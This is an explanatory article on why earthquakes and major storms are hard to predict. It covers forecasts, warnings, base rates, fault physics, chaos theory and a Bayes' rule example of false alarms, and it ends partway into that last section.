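# Why earthquakes and major storms are hard to predict, and how to word probabilistic warnings

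## Predictions, forecasts, hazard maps and warnings

Earthquakes and severe storms seldom strike any one place, but a single one can kill thousands of people. An earthquake is a sudden slip of two blocks of rock past each other. A hurricane is a rotating tropical storm with sustained winds of at least 74 miles per hour. Nobody can tell people the date, place and size of an earthquake beforehand, but once a hurricane exists, forecasters can tell them much of this some days ahead. Scientists can often give a probability for both. This raises the questions of why forecasters can so often state a probability but not a date, place and size, and how the words, numbers and ranges in a probabilistic warning change what people understand and do.

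The vocabulary has to come first, because everyday speech (and a fair amount of news coverage) treats "prediction", "forecast" and "warning" as one thing.

### Earthquakes and the names for them

A fault is the surface along which the blocks slip, according to *Science of Quakes*, a short introduction by Wald of the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes in the United States. Magnitude is one number for the size of the whole earthquake. Most seismologists prefer moment magnitude, which combines the area of fault that broke, the average distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock, according to *Earthquakes and Tsunamis*, a public booklet from the Japan Meteorological Agency. Each whole step up the scale means about 32 times as much energy. Shaking, unlike magnitude, differs from town to town, and Japan reports it on an intensity scale from 0 to 7.

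Earthquakes tend to come in sequences, close together in place and time. The largest earthquake in a sequence is the mainshock, the smaller ones before it are foreshocks, and the smaller ones after it are aftershocks. Seismologists can settle these names only once the sequence is over. In July 2019, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in Southern California was considered the mainshock until a 7.1 struck a day later and the 6.4 became a foreshock, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution explained at the time. Calling an earthquake a foreshock on the day it happens therefore means predicting that a larger one will follow, and that prediction is usually wrong. Worldwide, the chance that a larger earthquake follows nearby within a week is about 5%, according to the USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*.

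### The three elements of a prediction

A prediction is a statement that an event of a given size will happen at a given place and time. The USGS says in *Can you predict earthquakes?* that an earthquake prediction must give the date and time, location and magnitude, and that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in San Francisco at 3:00 p.m. on 15 July 2050. An equivalent hurricane prediction would be that a storm with 130-mile-an-hour winds will come ashore at Galveston, Texas, at 6:00 a.m. next Saturday.

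A meaningful earthquake prediction needs a time, a place and a magnitude. Without a time, it cannot fail, because no number of quiet years can disprove a claim that a magnitude 7 earthquake will hit San Francisco "sooner or later". Without a place, it is likely to come true by chance. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur about fifteen times a year worldwide, so someone who predicts one somewhere on Earth next month will be right about seven times in ten without knowing anything. Without a magnitude, a prediction is even more likely to come true, since instruments in a region like California detect small earthquakes every day.

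A prediction can specify a size, an area and a period and still be worthless. The USGS gives the example of a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, which always occurs. A tester therefore also has to ask how often a prediction would come true by chance. The USGS also criticises people who claim success when an earthquake only remotely fits what they said. The remedy is to set the margins in writing beforehand, including whose measurements will count, because agencies can differ. The Japan Meteorological Agency gave the earthquake off north-eastern Japan on 20 April 2026 a magnitude of 7.7, while the USGS recorded 7.4, as Scientific American reported in *Risk of 'megaquake' in Japan higher after powerful earthquake strikes* (2026). A prediction of "7.5 or larger" for that day and coast would have been correct by the Japanese measurement but wrong by the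 USGS one.

### Forecasts and hazard maps

A forecast gives the probability that an event of a given size will occur in a given area and time window. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, which Italy's civil protection department appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, distinguished forecasts from predictions in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. A prediction states that an event will or will not happen, while a forecast gives a probability above zero and below one. Mousavi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a 20% chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake in Southern California in the next 30 years. A hurricane forecast might give a 30% chance that hurricane-force winds will reach Tampa in the next five days. The US National Hurricane Center calculates such probabilities from about 1,000 possible versions of the storm's course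 and strength, which it generates by varying its official forecast based on the errors in its recent forecasts. For many other weather probabilities, agencies rely on ensembles, which are many runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions.

Some official usage is narrower. In *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, the USGS reserves "probabilities" for long-term chances and "forecasts" for shorter windows, mostly those after a large earthquake. The logic is the same over both periods, so "forecast" can serve for both.

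A probability means nothing without a time window, the period to which it applies. For a fault with no historical record of large earthquakes, geologists can still estimate how fast the two sides are moving past each other, and the USGS describes how to convert that speed into a yearly rate of earthquakes. If the earthquake in question needs 2 metres of slip and the fault accumulates 2 centimetres a year, it takes a hundred years to accumulate enough for one, so the rate is 1% a year. If that rate is constant, the chance is 26% over the next 30 years and about 1 in 5,200 over the next week. Both figures express the same estimate, and a newspaper could accurately print either, but they would give readers very different ideas of the danger.

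That 1 in 5,200 is also a base rate, which is how often the event happens in ordinary periods of the same length. A good forecast for a particular week starts from the base rate and adjusts it up or down based on the evidence.

A hazard map shows how likely each place is to experience shaking, flooding or wind of a given strength over a long period, from any earthquake or storm. The USGS national maps, for example, show builders how strongly the ground in an area is likely to shake within 50 years, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* The closest equivalent for hurricanes is the flood map. US flood maps mark the land that has at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year is often called a "hundred-year flood", after its return period, the average time between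 floods of that size. An engineer choosing the strength of a beam needs this kind of information, but doesn't need to know when an earthquake or storm will happen.

### Warnings, and the special case of early warning

A warning tells people about a threat and what to do about it. It usually rests on a forecast, but a forecast does not tell people what to do. After an earthquake struck off Sanriku, the north-eastern coast of Japan's main island, at 16:52 on 20 April 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued an advisory at 19:30 about a possible larger earthquake to follow, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's official account, *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* (2026). In the forecast behind the advisory, officials put the chance of a "megaquake", one of magnitude 8 or more, at 1% for the next week or so, compared with 0.1% in normal times, as Yamaguchi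 (2026) reported in *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega-quake*.

The advisory asked people in 182 municipalities to carry on with ordinary life but be ready to leave at once if they felt a tremor or heard a tsunami warning. It did not ask anyone to evacuate in advance. The Cabinet Office's *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), published a year earlier, advised people to keep their emergency kit by the bed, turn up their phone and sleep in the room that is easiest to escape from. It also explains that the advisory lasts a week because that is about as long as people can keep up that level of readiness. The length of the advisory therefore has little to do with seismology, and the danger continues after it ends. When the week was up, the authorities lifted the advisory and asked residents to go on preparing, Jiji Press reported in *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week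 after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026).

The US National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane warning when it expects hurricane-force winds somewhere along a named stretch of coast. It aims to issue the warning 36 hours before winds of tropical-storm strength arrive, because outdoor preparation becomes dangerous once those winds begin. Researchers score warnings mainly by their hit rate, the share of events that had a warning, and their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no event after them.

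Earthquake early warning sounds like prediction and is nothing of the kind. The system waits for an earthquake to begin and then tries to outrun it. A rupture sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves at about 7 kilometres a second and slower, much more destructive S-waves at about 4. Seismometers near the source pick up the P-waves, computers estimate the location and size, and an alert goes out to places that the S-waves have yet to reach. Suppose the alert is ready 10 seconds after the rupture starts. The S-waves need 25 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away, so people there have 15 seconds to get under a table. At 30 kilometres the S-waves arrive after seven and a half seconds, before the alert. The places that shake hardest often get no notice at all, a limit that the Japanese agency states plainly in its booklet. On 20 April 2026 the public alert went out 19.8 seconds after the first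 detection, by which time the S-waves had travelled at least 80 kilometres. (The agency's system also sends out messages named "forecasts", with estimates of shaking for factories and other subscribers. These, too, concern an earthquake already under way.)

Satellites track a hurricane for days before it reaches land, so every hurricane warning concerns something that has already started. Since 2017 the National Hurricane Center has also issued warnings for disturbances that have not yet become tropical storms, but these too are already visible in satellite images. The equivalent of predicting an earthquake would be to name the day and place of a hurricane's landfall before any disturbance had formed.

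### What a probability means for a single event

The 1% chance of a megaquake in the third week of April 2026 is most usefully read as a frequency among similar cases, since that week happened only once. The agency had searched the world's earthquake records and found that about one in a hundred earthquakes of moment magnitude 7 or more led to one of 8 or more within a week, according to Jiji Press' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake*, which covered an earlier advisory for the same coast in December 2025. Scientific American described the figure as a calculation from stress changes around the Japan Trench, but the agency's booklet also attributes it to worldwide records, and the agency is the better source for its own figure.

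Unlike the probability that a coin lands heads, a probability of this sort depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. For the Nankai Trough, farther south-west, the same booklet gives a chance of one in a few hundred that an earthquake of 7.8 or more will follow one of 7.0 or more within a week. That is lower than the Sanriku figure, even though the second earthquake need not be as large. Both figures can be right only if the cases were counted differently, perhaps in how near the second earthquake had to be to the first.

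The probability gain is the forecast probability divided by the base rate. Off Sanriku, the forecast was 1% and the base rate was 0.1%, so the gain was ten. A gain can sound alarming even when the probability is small. "Ten times more likely than usual" and "99% likely not to happen" both describe the same week off Sanriku. If a megaquake struck on the Nankai Trough, the chance of another one nearby within a week would rise to between 2.1% and 77%, which is 100 to 3,600 times the normal level, according to research that Science News described in *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. At the low end of that range, a second megaquake would still be very unlikely despite the hundredfold gain.

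One outcome can seldom show whether a probabilistic forecast was right. During the 2019 earthquake sequence in California, seismologists announced a 5% chance of a larger earthquake within a few days, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake followed. "That was that 1 in 20 chance and it actually happened", the seismologist Lucy Jones recalled in ABC7's *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor*. The larger earthquake did not make the forecast wrong, because events given a 5% chance should happen about 1 time in 20.

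A quiet week is even weaker evidence. If one forecaster gives an earthquake a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, a week without one favours the first by only 1.1 to 1, because they gave that outcome chances of 99% and 90%. An earthquake would favour the second by ten to one, which is real evidence, though well short of proof. A single outcome can refute only a forecaster who says 0% or 100%, and in the commission's terms that forecaster has made a prediction.

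Forecasters can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. When a meteorologist gives a 60% chance of rain, it should rain on about 60 of every 100 such days, and a year or two of forecasts is enough to check this. Checking megaquake advisories takes much longer. Japan introduced the Hokkaido and Sanriku advisory in December 2022 and had issued it twice by April 2026. At that rate, issuing a hundred advisories would take about 170 years. Even then, if the true chance of a megaquake were exactly 1% after each advisory, there would be a 37% chance that none followed any of the hundred.

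Calibration is also easier to achieve than it looks. A forecaster who gave the Sanriku coast a 0.1% chance of a large earthquake every week, whether or not an advisory was in effect, would be well calibrated in the long run if that matched the base rate. But those forecasts would not help people decide which weeks to keep an emergency kit by the bed.

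## What theory says about faults and about the atmosphere

A forecast can identify dangerous weeks only if something measurable distinguishes them from ordinary ones. For an earthquake, that would be a difference between a fault that is about to slip and one that will hold for another century. For a storm, it would be a state of the atmosphere today from which forecasters can calculate next week's weather. Meteorologists have much of this information, but seismologists have very little.

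### Stick-slip and the sizes of earthquakes

The plates of the Earth's outer shell move past one another at a few centimetres a year. Friction holds most of the faults between them still, so the rock on either side bends and stores energy. Eventually the force along the fault exceeds the friction, the fault slips by up to several metres within seconds, the rock springs back and the fault locks again. Physicists call this stick-slip motion. A heavy box pulled steadily across a floor with an elastic cord moves the same way, sitting still and then jerking forward.

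Surveys of the ground show the same build-up and release. Over several decades before a magnitude 7.2 earthquake at Kalapana, Hawaii, in 1975, the rock was squeezed by about 4 parts in 10,000, and the earthquake released the same amount, as the seismologist Max Wyss pointed out in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997), an exchange of letters in the journal *Science*.

Earthquakes are hard to predict because faults don't slip at equal intervals. Friction differs from patch to patch, one earthquake may release less of the stored energy than the last, and earthquakes on neighbouring faults add or remove stress. Mousavi and colleagues recount that seismologists in the 1980s predicted that an earthquake would strike Parkfield, on California's San Andreas Fault, before 1993, but it came in 2004. Great earthquakes had struck central Japan about every 120 years, and by the late 1970s more than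 120 years had passed since the last, so Japanese scientists expected another soon. The New Statesman noted in 2001 that it had still not arrived.

The sizes of earthquakes follow a more regular pattern than their dates. In any large region, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole unit of magnitude. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter established this in 1944, and the Gutenberg-Richter law is written as log₁₀ N = a − bM. Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given area and period, a depends on how active the area is, and b is usually close to 1. The world has about fifteen earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year, so by this law it should have about 150 of magnitude 6 or more, 1,500 of magnitude 5 or more, and one or two of magnitude 8 or more.

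The law lets seismologists estimate the rate of large earthquakes from small ones, which are plentiful. Suppose instruments in a region record ten earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year. If b is 1, the region should average one a year of magnitude 5 or more, one every ten years of magnitude 6 or more, and one every hundred years of magnitude 7 or more, a rate of 1% a year. The estimate is sensitive to b. The magnitude 7 rate would be 2% a year if b were 0.9, and 0.5% if b were 1.1. The law also overestimates the rate of the largest earthquakes, partly because the length of a region's faults is limited.

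Small earthquakes do little to relieve the stress that causes large ones. It would take about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 7, but under the Gutenberg-Richter law only about 100 occur for each magnitude 7.

In a given region, an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more has about a one in a thousand chance of reaching magnitude 7. To predict the large earthquakes, a seismologist would need to distinguish them from the rest, ideally before they start.

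### Why a large rupture may begin like a small one

An earthquake starts at one point on a fault and spreads along it at about 3 kilometres a second. Each patch that slips adds load to the patch next to it, which slips too if it was already close to failing. The rupture stops when it reaches rock that is too strong, or carries too little stress, to slip under the added load. A rupture that stops after a few hundred metres is a magnitude 4 earthquake, and one that runs for 50 kilometres is about a magnitude 7. If this account is complete, the final size depends on the condition of rock that the rupture has yet to reach, not on anything at the starting point.

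Münchmeyer, Leser and Tilmann (2022), in *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability*, tested this with recordings of real earthquakes. At each moment of a rupture, they estimated the probability of each possible final size from what instruments had recorded so far. They did this with reconstructions of how fast each earthquake released its energy, and with the P-waves that reached distant seismometers. In both kinds of data, large and small earthquakes looked alike until about half of the rupture was over. Even then, they found no sign of strong patches further along the fault that might break later. A rupture that is going to last a minute would therefore look like a much smaller one for its first half-minute, which seriously limits early warning.

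Nielsen (2024), however, calculated in *Earthquakes big and small* that a rupture accelerates more slowly when it breaks out of a larger starting patch. Small faults have no room for large patches, so a slow, broad start may be a hint that the earthquake could become large. The hint is only probabilistic, and a fast start does not rule out a large earthquake, which can also begin on a small patch. Münchmeyer and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because they looked for early differences in real recordings and found none, whereas Nielsen's calculation concerns theoretical ruptures. Nielsen's signal would also appear only once the earthquake was under way, so it might improve an alert by a few seconds but could not help anybody predict the earthquake the day before.

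### Slow preparation or a chain of triggering

Seismologists have two main accounts of what, if anything, can be detected before a rupture starts. In the preslip account, part of the fault begins to creep, too slowly to send out seismic waves. The creeping patch grows until it reaches a critical size, then accelerates into an ordinary rupture. In the cascade account, a small earthquake happens to add stress to a neighbouring patch, which slips in another earthquake, which may set off a third. Most of these chains die out, but occasionally one of the earthquakes is very large and becomes the mainshock.

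| | Preslip | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| What happens beforehand | A patch of fault creeps silently and grows | Ordinary small earthquakes set off others |
| What foreshocks are | A by-product of the creep | Links in the chain, no different from other small earthquakes |
| What prediction would require | Instruments that can detect the creep | A way to tell which chain will produce a large earthquake |

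When seismologists line up many earthquake sequences by the time of the mainshock, the average rate of foreshocks climbs as the mainshock approaches. *Nucleation of laboratory earthquakes* (2021) explains that this pattern offered a possible route to prediction. However, statistical models with no preparatory process reproduce most of it, so it is weaker evidence for preslip than it once seemed. If every earthquake raises the rate of later ones nearby, and raises it most in the first hours, then anyone who looks back from a given earthquake will tend to find a cluster of others just before it.

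*Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity*, a study of Southern California's earthquake records, concluded that triggering was enough to explain the timing, location and magnitudes of foreshocks, and that large earthquakes were no more predictable from these patterns than small ones. It left open the possibility that foreshocks have unusual waveforms or directions of slip that could distinguish them in real time. It also noted that the earthquake that sets off a mainshock may often be too small to appear in the catalogue. A mainshock without recorded foreshocks is therefore not evidence against a cascade.

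Laboratory experiments provide the best support for preslip. In *Pore pressure change during nucleation and slip along experimental faults* (2026), researchers forced faults in rock samples to slip while measuring the faults' movement and the water pressure in the rock. The faults crept by up to tens of micrometres before they gave way, and longer creep generally meant more slip. The water pressure also fell beforehand, but the size of the fall had little to do with how much the fault had crept or where. A fall in water pressure is one of the more promising warning signs, yet it was a poor guide to the creep even with sensors all over a small sample.

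Natural faults are much harder to watch. A rough calculation shows that if a patch of fault 1 kilometre square and 10 kilometres down crept by 1 centimetre, the ground above would move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. GPS stations can detect only movements of a few millimetres or more. If the patch were 10 kilometres square and crept by 10 centimetres, the ground would move by about a centimetre, which GPS could detect. Slow slip on that larger scale does happen. *Nucleation of laboratory earthquakes* cites cases in which foreshocks before great earthquakes coincided with slow slip close to where the rupture later began. But slow slip often ends without a large earthquake, so detecting it is not enough to predict one.

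The two accounts can both be true of different earthquakes, or of different stages of the same one. A cascade would be worse for prediction because it would produce no warning signal for even the best instruments to detect. Preslip would produce a signal, but possibly one too faint to measure from the surface.

### The dispute of the late 1990s

In 1997, *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, by Geller, Jackson and two colleagues, turned these doubts into a general case against prediction. It required a prediction to be reliable and accurate enough to justify the cost of responses such as evacuations and factory closures. Large earthquakes would be predictable in this sense only if they were unusual events that arose from specific physical states. Geller and colleagues argued that they are not, and that the Earth's crust is in a state of self-organised criticality.

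The usual illustration of self-organised criticality is a pile of sand. As grains drop onto it one at a time, the pile steepens until the next grain may move nothing, set off a small slide, or bring down a whole side. The avalanches follow a rule like the Gutenberg-Richter law, with many small and few large, and the grain that starts a large avalanche is like any other. Geller and colleagues held that any small earthquake similarly has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the rock throughout a large volume, which nobody can measure, and seismologists had no quantitative theory that could use the measurements anyway. Geller and colleagues also thought that the record of claimed warning signs was poor, and that each failure made the next attempt less likely to succeed. In their view, it made no practical difference whether prediction was impossible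 or merely "fiendishly difficult".

Wyss replied in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* that the slip on a fault is not always as sudden as they claimed. Between 10% and 30% of large earthquakes have foreshocks days to months beforehand, which he took as a sign of a preparatory process that better measurements might reveal. Rock in the laboratory also changes measurably before it breaks. As for the sandpile, Wyss argued that the Gutenberg-Richter law describes only the sizes of the cracks available to break. Even a large crack cannot produce a large earthquake if the rock has built up no strain, and surveys such as the one at Kalapana show that strain builds up and is then released. *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction* similarly argued that self-organised criticality may hold for a whole continent, but that a large earthquake takes the surrounding region out of the critical state.

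Geller and colleagues answered in the same exchange by comparing earthquakes to road accidents. Speeding often comes before a crash, but it seldom leads to one, and even after a crash has begun, its severity depends on how the drivers and cars interact. In their comparison, foreshocks are like speeding because seismologists can identify them only after the main earthquake. They accepted that strain accumulates, but replied that earthquakes are too irregular for anyone to predict a date from it. They also thought much of the crust was close to failure at any time, since the 1992 Landers earthquake in California had triggered others more than 1,000 kilometres away.

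Geller's side had the stronger argument about foreshocks. If 10% to 30% of large earthquakes have foreshocks, then an alarm after every possible foreshock would miss at least 70% of large earthquakes. Most of the alarms would also be false, because the worldwide chance that a larger earthquake follows within a week is only about 5%. Wyss had the stronger argument about strain. A fault that slipped by 5 metres last year is unlikely to do so again this year, which helps with estimates over decades but not with predicting the week of an earthquake. Geller and colleagues could not show that prediction is impossible in principle. Failed searches are evidence about the methods people have tried, and self-organised criticality is a model that the crust may fit only roughly.

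In 1999 *Nature* held a seven-week debate on whether reliably predicting individual earthquakes was a realistic scientific goal. According to Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, some contributors thought that decades of failed searches counted heavily against the possibility of predicting an earthquake's time, place and magnitude. Others thought it premature to call earthquakes unpredictable when scientists had so few observations and understood so little about how ruptures begin. Those in between pointed out that earthquakes are neither regular nor completely random, since they concentrate on faults and cluster in time, and wanted to find out how much of this structure forecasters could use. This intermediate position has shaped most of the work since, which measures how much better than chance a probability forecast can do.

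### Sensitivity to initial conditions

The problem is different for weather forecasters, who can calculate the future state of the atmosphere from its present state but never know the present state exactly. In the early 1960s, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, re-entered numbers from an earlier run of a simple computer weather model. He typed 0.506 instead of 0.506127, a difference of less than 0.1%, and the model produced completely different weather, according to the mathematics magazine Plus.

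Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained why this should happen. He reduced convection, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, to three equations. They contain no randomness, so the same starting values always give the same result, but their solutions never settle down or repeat. He also argued more generally that a system whose values stay within limits must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the system would then roughly retrace its past and so repeat itself. The weather does not appear to repeat itself, so small differences must grow. Because observations always contain errors, a precise forecast for the distant future is therefore impossible. Lorenz could not tell from the three equations whether the distant future meant "a few days or a few centuries".

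The answer depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose a forecast starts with the centre of a low-pressure system 50 kilometres out of place, the error doubles every three days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 800 kilometres. The error goes from 50 to 100, 200, 400 and 800 kilometres in four doublings, so the forecast is useful for 12 days. Halving the starting error to 25 kilometres adds one doubling, or three days. Observations ten times as accurate add about ten days. (In reality growth slows as the error becomes large, so these figures are only a sketch.)

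The doubling time matters as much as the starting error. Lorenz (1975) reported doubling times of about four days in simple early models and mostly two to four days in larger ones. The forecast in the example would be useless after 8 days if the error doubled every two days, and after 16 if it doubled every four.

On this reasoning, the forecast range has no absolute limit. In a forecast for two months ahead, the error would double twenty times, so the observations would have to place the storm to within 76 centimetres. That would be prohibitively expensive, but each halving of the initial error would still add the same number of days to the range.

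### Why small scales set a limit

In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small weather features limit how far ahead forecasters can predict large ones. Weather has structure at every scale, from low-pressure systems 1,000 kilometres across down to thunderstorms, single clouds and gusts. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger features. If a model puts a thunderstorm in the wrong place, it releases the storm's heat in the wrong place, the surrounding winds shift, and a few days later the low-pressure system has the wrong shape. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict features the size of a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, low-pressure systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

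Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows why better computers do not remove the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air within each box as uniform. Suppose a model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features, but errors in these grow twice as fast, so this adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarter days. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on, never passes 14 days, however small the boxes become.

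The same holds for observations. Palmer recounts that Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the typical uncertainty at the start of a forecast by 1,000. If errors always doubled every three days, this would have extended the forecast by about a month. But in a physics-based weather model, the tiny errors grew very fast at the smallest scales, and much of the benefit disappeared.

The main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that its equations describe flow in two dimensions, while the mix of large and small eddies he assumed is typical of turbulence in three. The same study notes that the idea of a finite range of predictability is nevertheless widely accepted. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit was a rigorous mathematical property of the equations of fluid flow.

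A more practical objection is that large-scale errors may matter more than small-scale ones in today's forecasts. Durran and Weyn (2016) pointed out that, in Lorenz's own calculations, an error of a given absolute size degrades a forecast about as much whether it starts at the largest scale or the smallest. Small errors in the large-scale winds are common, and Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors dominated in detailed simulations of two winter storms. Forecasts could therefore improve in the short run, because large-scale errors are the ones that more satellites and better use of their data can reduce.

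### From error growth to a probability

A single run of a weather model gives one outcome for each place and hour. This is strictly a prediction, although meteorologists call it a forecast. Many slightly different states of the atmosphere are consistent with the same observations. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, describes these possible true states as an ensemble, which forecasters approximate with a sample. To get a probability, they make small changes to the starting conditions, about as large as the likely errors in them, and run the model once from each version, typically 50 runs in all.

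If 15 of the 50 forecast runs show a gale in Hamburg on Thursday, the raw probability of a gale is 30%. The runs start almost identical, and their differences grow at a rate that varies from day to day, so some forecasts for next week deserve much more confidence than others. When the atmosphere is in a predictable state, most of the runs agree even after a week. At other times they differ widely within three days, and the probability of a gale falls back towards its base rate.

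An event with a 1% chance will be absent from all 50 runs of an ensemble about 60% of the time, so a count of zero does not mean the event cannot happen. The runs also share any fault in the model. Forecasters reduce this problem by adding random variation to the formulas that stand in for clouds and other features too small for the boxes, a practice that Palmer dates to 1999. They also correct the raw percentages by comparing past forecasts with what happened. For example, if gales occurred on only 20% of the days with a raw probability of 30%, a raw 30% should be published as 20%.

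### Tracks, strength and tornadoes

Some features of a storm are easier to forecast than others because they depend on processes at different scales. A hurricane moves mainly because the surrounding winds carry it along. These winds extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and errors at that scale take days to grow. Satellites and weather balloons observe the winds, and even a coarse model represents them well.

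A hurricane's strength depends on much smaller features. Its strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm centre. The eyewall may be only 10 or 20 kilometres thick, so a model with 10-kilometre boxes represents each side of it with one or two boxes. The storm takes its energy from warm seawater, so its strength depends on how deep the warm layer is. It also depends on spray and friction at the sea surface, which are hard to measure because few instruments survive there. Dry air can weaken the storm if it reaches the centre. Rapid intensification, in which the winds strengthen by at least 35 miles per hour within a day, often depends on bursts of thunderstorms near the centre, and individual thunderstorms are predictable only for an hour or so. Even when forecasters can see that conditions are favourable, with warm water and little change of wind with height,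 they may not know whether or when the storm will strengthen.

Tornadoes are an extreme case because a typical one is perhaps 100 or 200 metres wide and lasts only minutes. A global model with 10-kilometre boxes cannot represent a tornado, since even one 200 metres wide covers only about 0.03% of a box's area. Finer regional models, with boxes a few kilometres wide, can produce the parent thunderstorm but not the tornado. Radar can also miss the rotation that matters most, which is close to the ground. Because the Earth curves and the beam points slightly upward, the lowest beam of a weather radar 100 kilometres away passes nearly 1.5 kilometres above the ground. Forecasters can often recognise, some days ahead, air that is likely to produce tornadoes somewhere in a region, so they can give a probability for the region long before anyone could name a town.

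### How far ahead the limits lie

The two-week limit on weather forecasts, often credited to Lorenz, comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. Later work with better models has mostly given similar or slightly longer limits. According to Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, a 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang found that reliable forecasts of daily mid-latitude weather reach nine or ten days, and that better technology could add another four or five. Experiments with models fine enough to represent thunderstorms found that errors stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. An ensemble average, which smooths out the unpredictable details, keeps some skill for about 23 days. These figures appear in a survey of earlier estimates in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond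 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), which itself found a much longer range.

Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they adjusted the starting conditions until the run matched the actual weather over the following two weeks. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of cases adjusted to fit 32 days, some skill remained until day 33. They describe this as proof that such starting conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast, since their method requires knowing the outcome. There is also reason to think that some of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast, since the same starting conditions improved the forecasts of a different machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, on day four.

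GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring this limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning and physics-based models by giving them smaller and smaller starting errors. In the physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as Lorenz's 1969 argument implies. In the machine-learning models, errors grew at the same modest rate however small they were at the start. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. In the version of Pangu-Weather that advances an hour at a time, tiny errors grew much faster than in the one-day version, and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2. A machine-learning model can therefore make excellent forecasts and still be a poor guide to how far ahead forecasting is possible. About two weeks, perhaps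 three, remains the best-supported limit for day-to-day weather in the mid-latitudes.

Seismologists have no equivalent figure because they cannot do the experiment that produces it. A meteorologist can run a realistic model twice from slightly different starting points and time how long the runs stay together. This is possible because the equations of air flow are known and satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere every day, at least on its larger scales. The same experiment for a fault would have to start from the stress and strength of the rock at every point along it. Large earthquakes commonly begin 5 to 20 kilometres underground, where seismologists have almost no direct measurements. They infer the stress from surface movements and past earthquakes, and take their friction laws from laboratory samples. Mousavi and colleagues note that statistical models, which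 use only the record of past earthquakes, often outperform models based on physics. In weather forecasting, by contrast, physics-based models worked well enough to be the standard for decades.

Forecasters also get far more practice with the atmosphere than with faults. They can check tomorrow's forecast tomorrow and find a model's errors within weeks, whereas a fault may produce one large earthquake in several centuries.

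Münchmeyer and colleagues estimate that an earthquake's size becomes apparent no earlier than about halfway through the rupture. For earthquakes that have not begun, Zhuang and Sornette propose measuring predictability by how much the record of past events reduces uncertainty about future ones. Most of the known predictability of when and where earthquakes occur comes from clustering and from some areas being more active than others. The standard clustering models, such as ETAS (the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model), assume that each new earthquake's magnitude is independent of everything that came before, but seismologists have not established how far that is true.

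## The arithmetic of rare events

Even if seismologists found a measurable change that tends to come before large earthquakes, warnings based on it could still be wrong nearly every time, because large earthquakes are rare. The same arithmetic applies to tornadoes and other severe storms. Rarity also makes forecasts hard to score, slow to test and awkward to act on.

### A good sign that is usually wrong

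Suppose a region has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large earthquake in any week, or about one every 19 years. Suppose also that a sign, such as a change in well water levels, appears before 80% of these earthquakes but also in 5% of ordinary weeks.

In 100,000 weeks, about 100 will have a large earthquake, and the sign will appear before 80 of them. It will also appear in 5% of the other 99,900 weeks, which is 4,995. So the sign appears 5,075 times, and an earthquake follows in 80 of them. Seeing the sign therefore raises the chance of an earthquake from 0.1% to about 1.6%, and about 98 alarms in 100 are false.

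The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event once a piece of evidence has come in:

P(earthquake, given the sign) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

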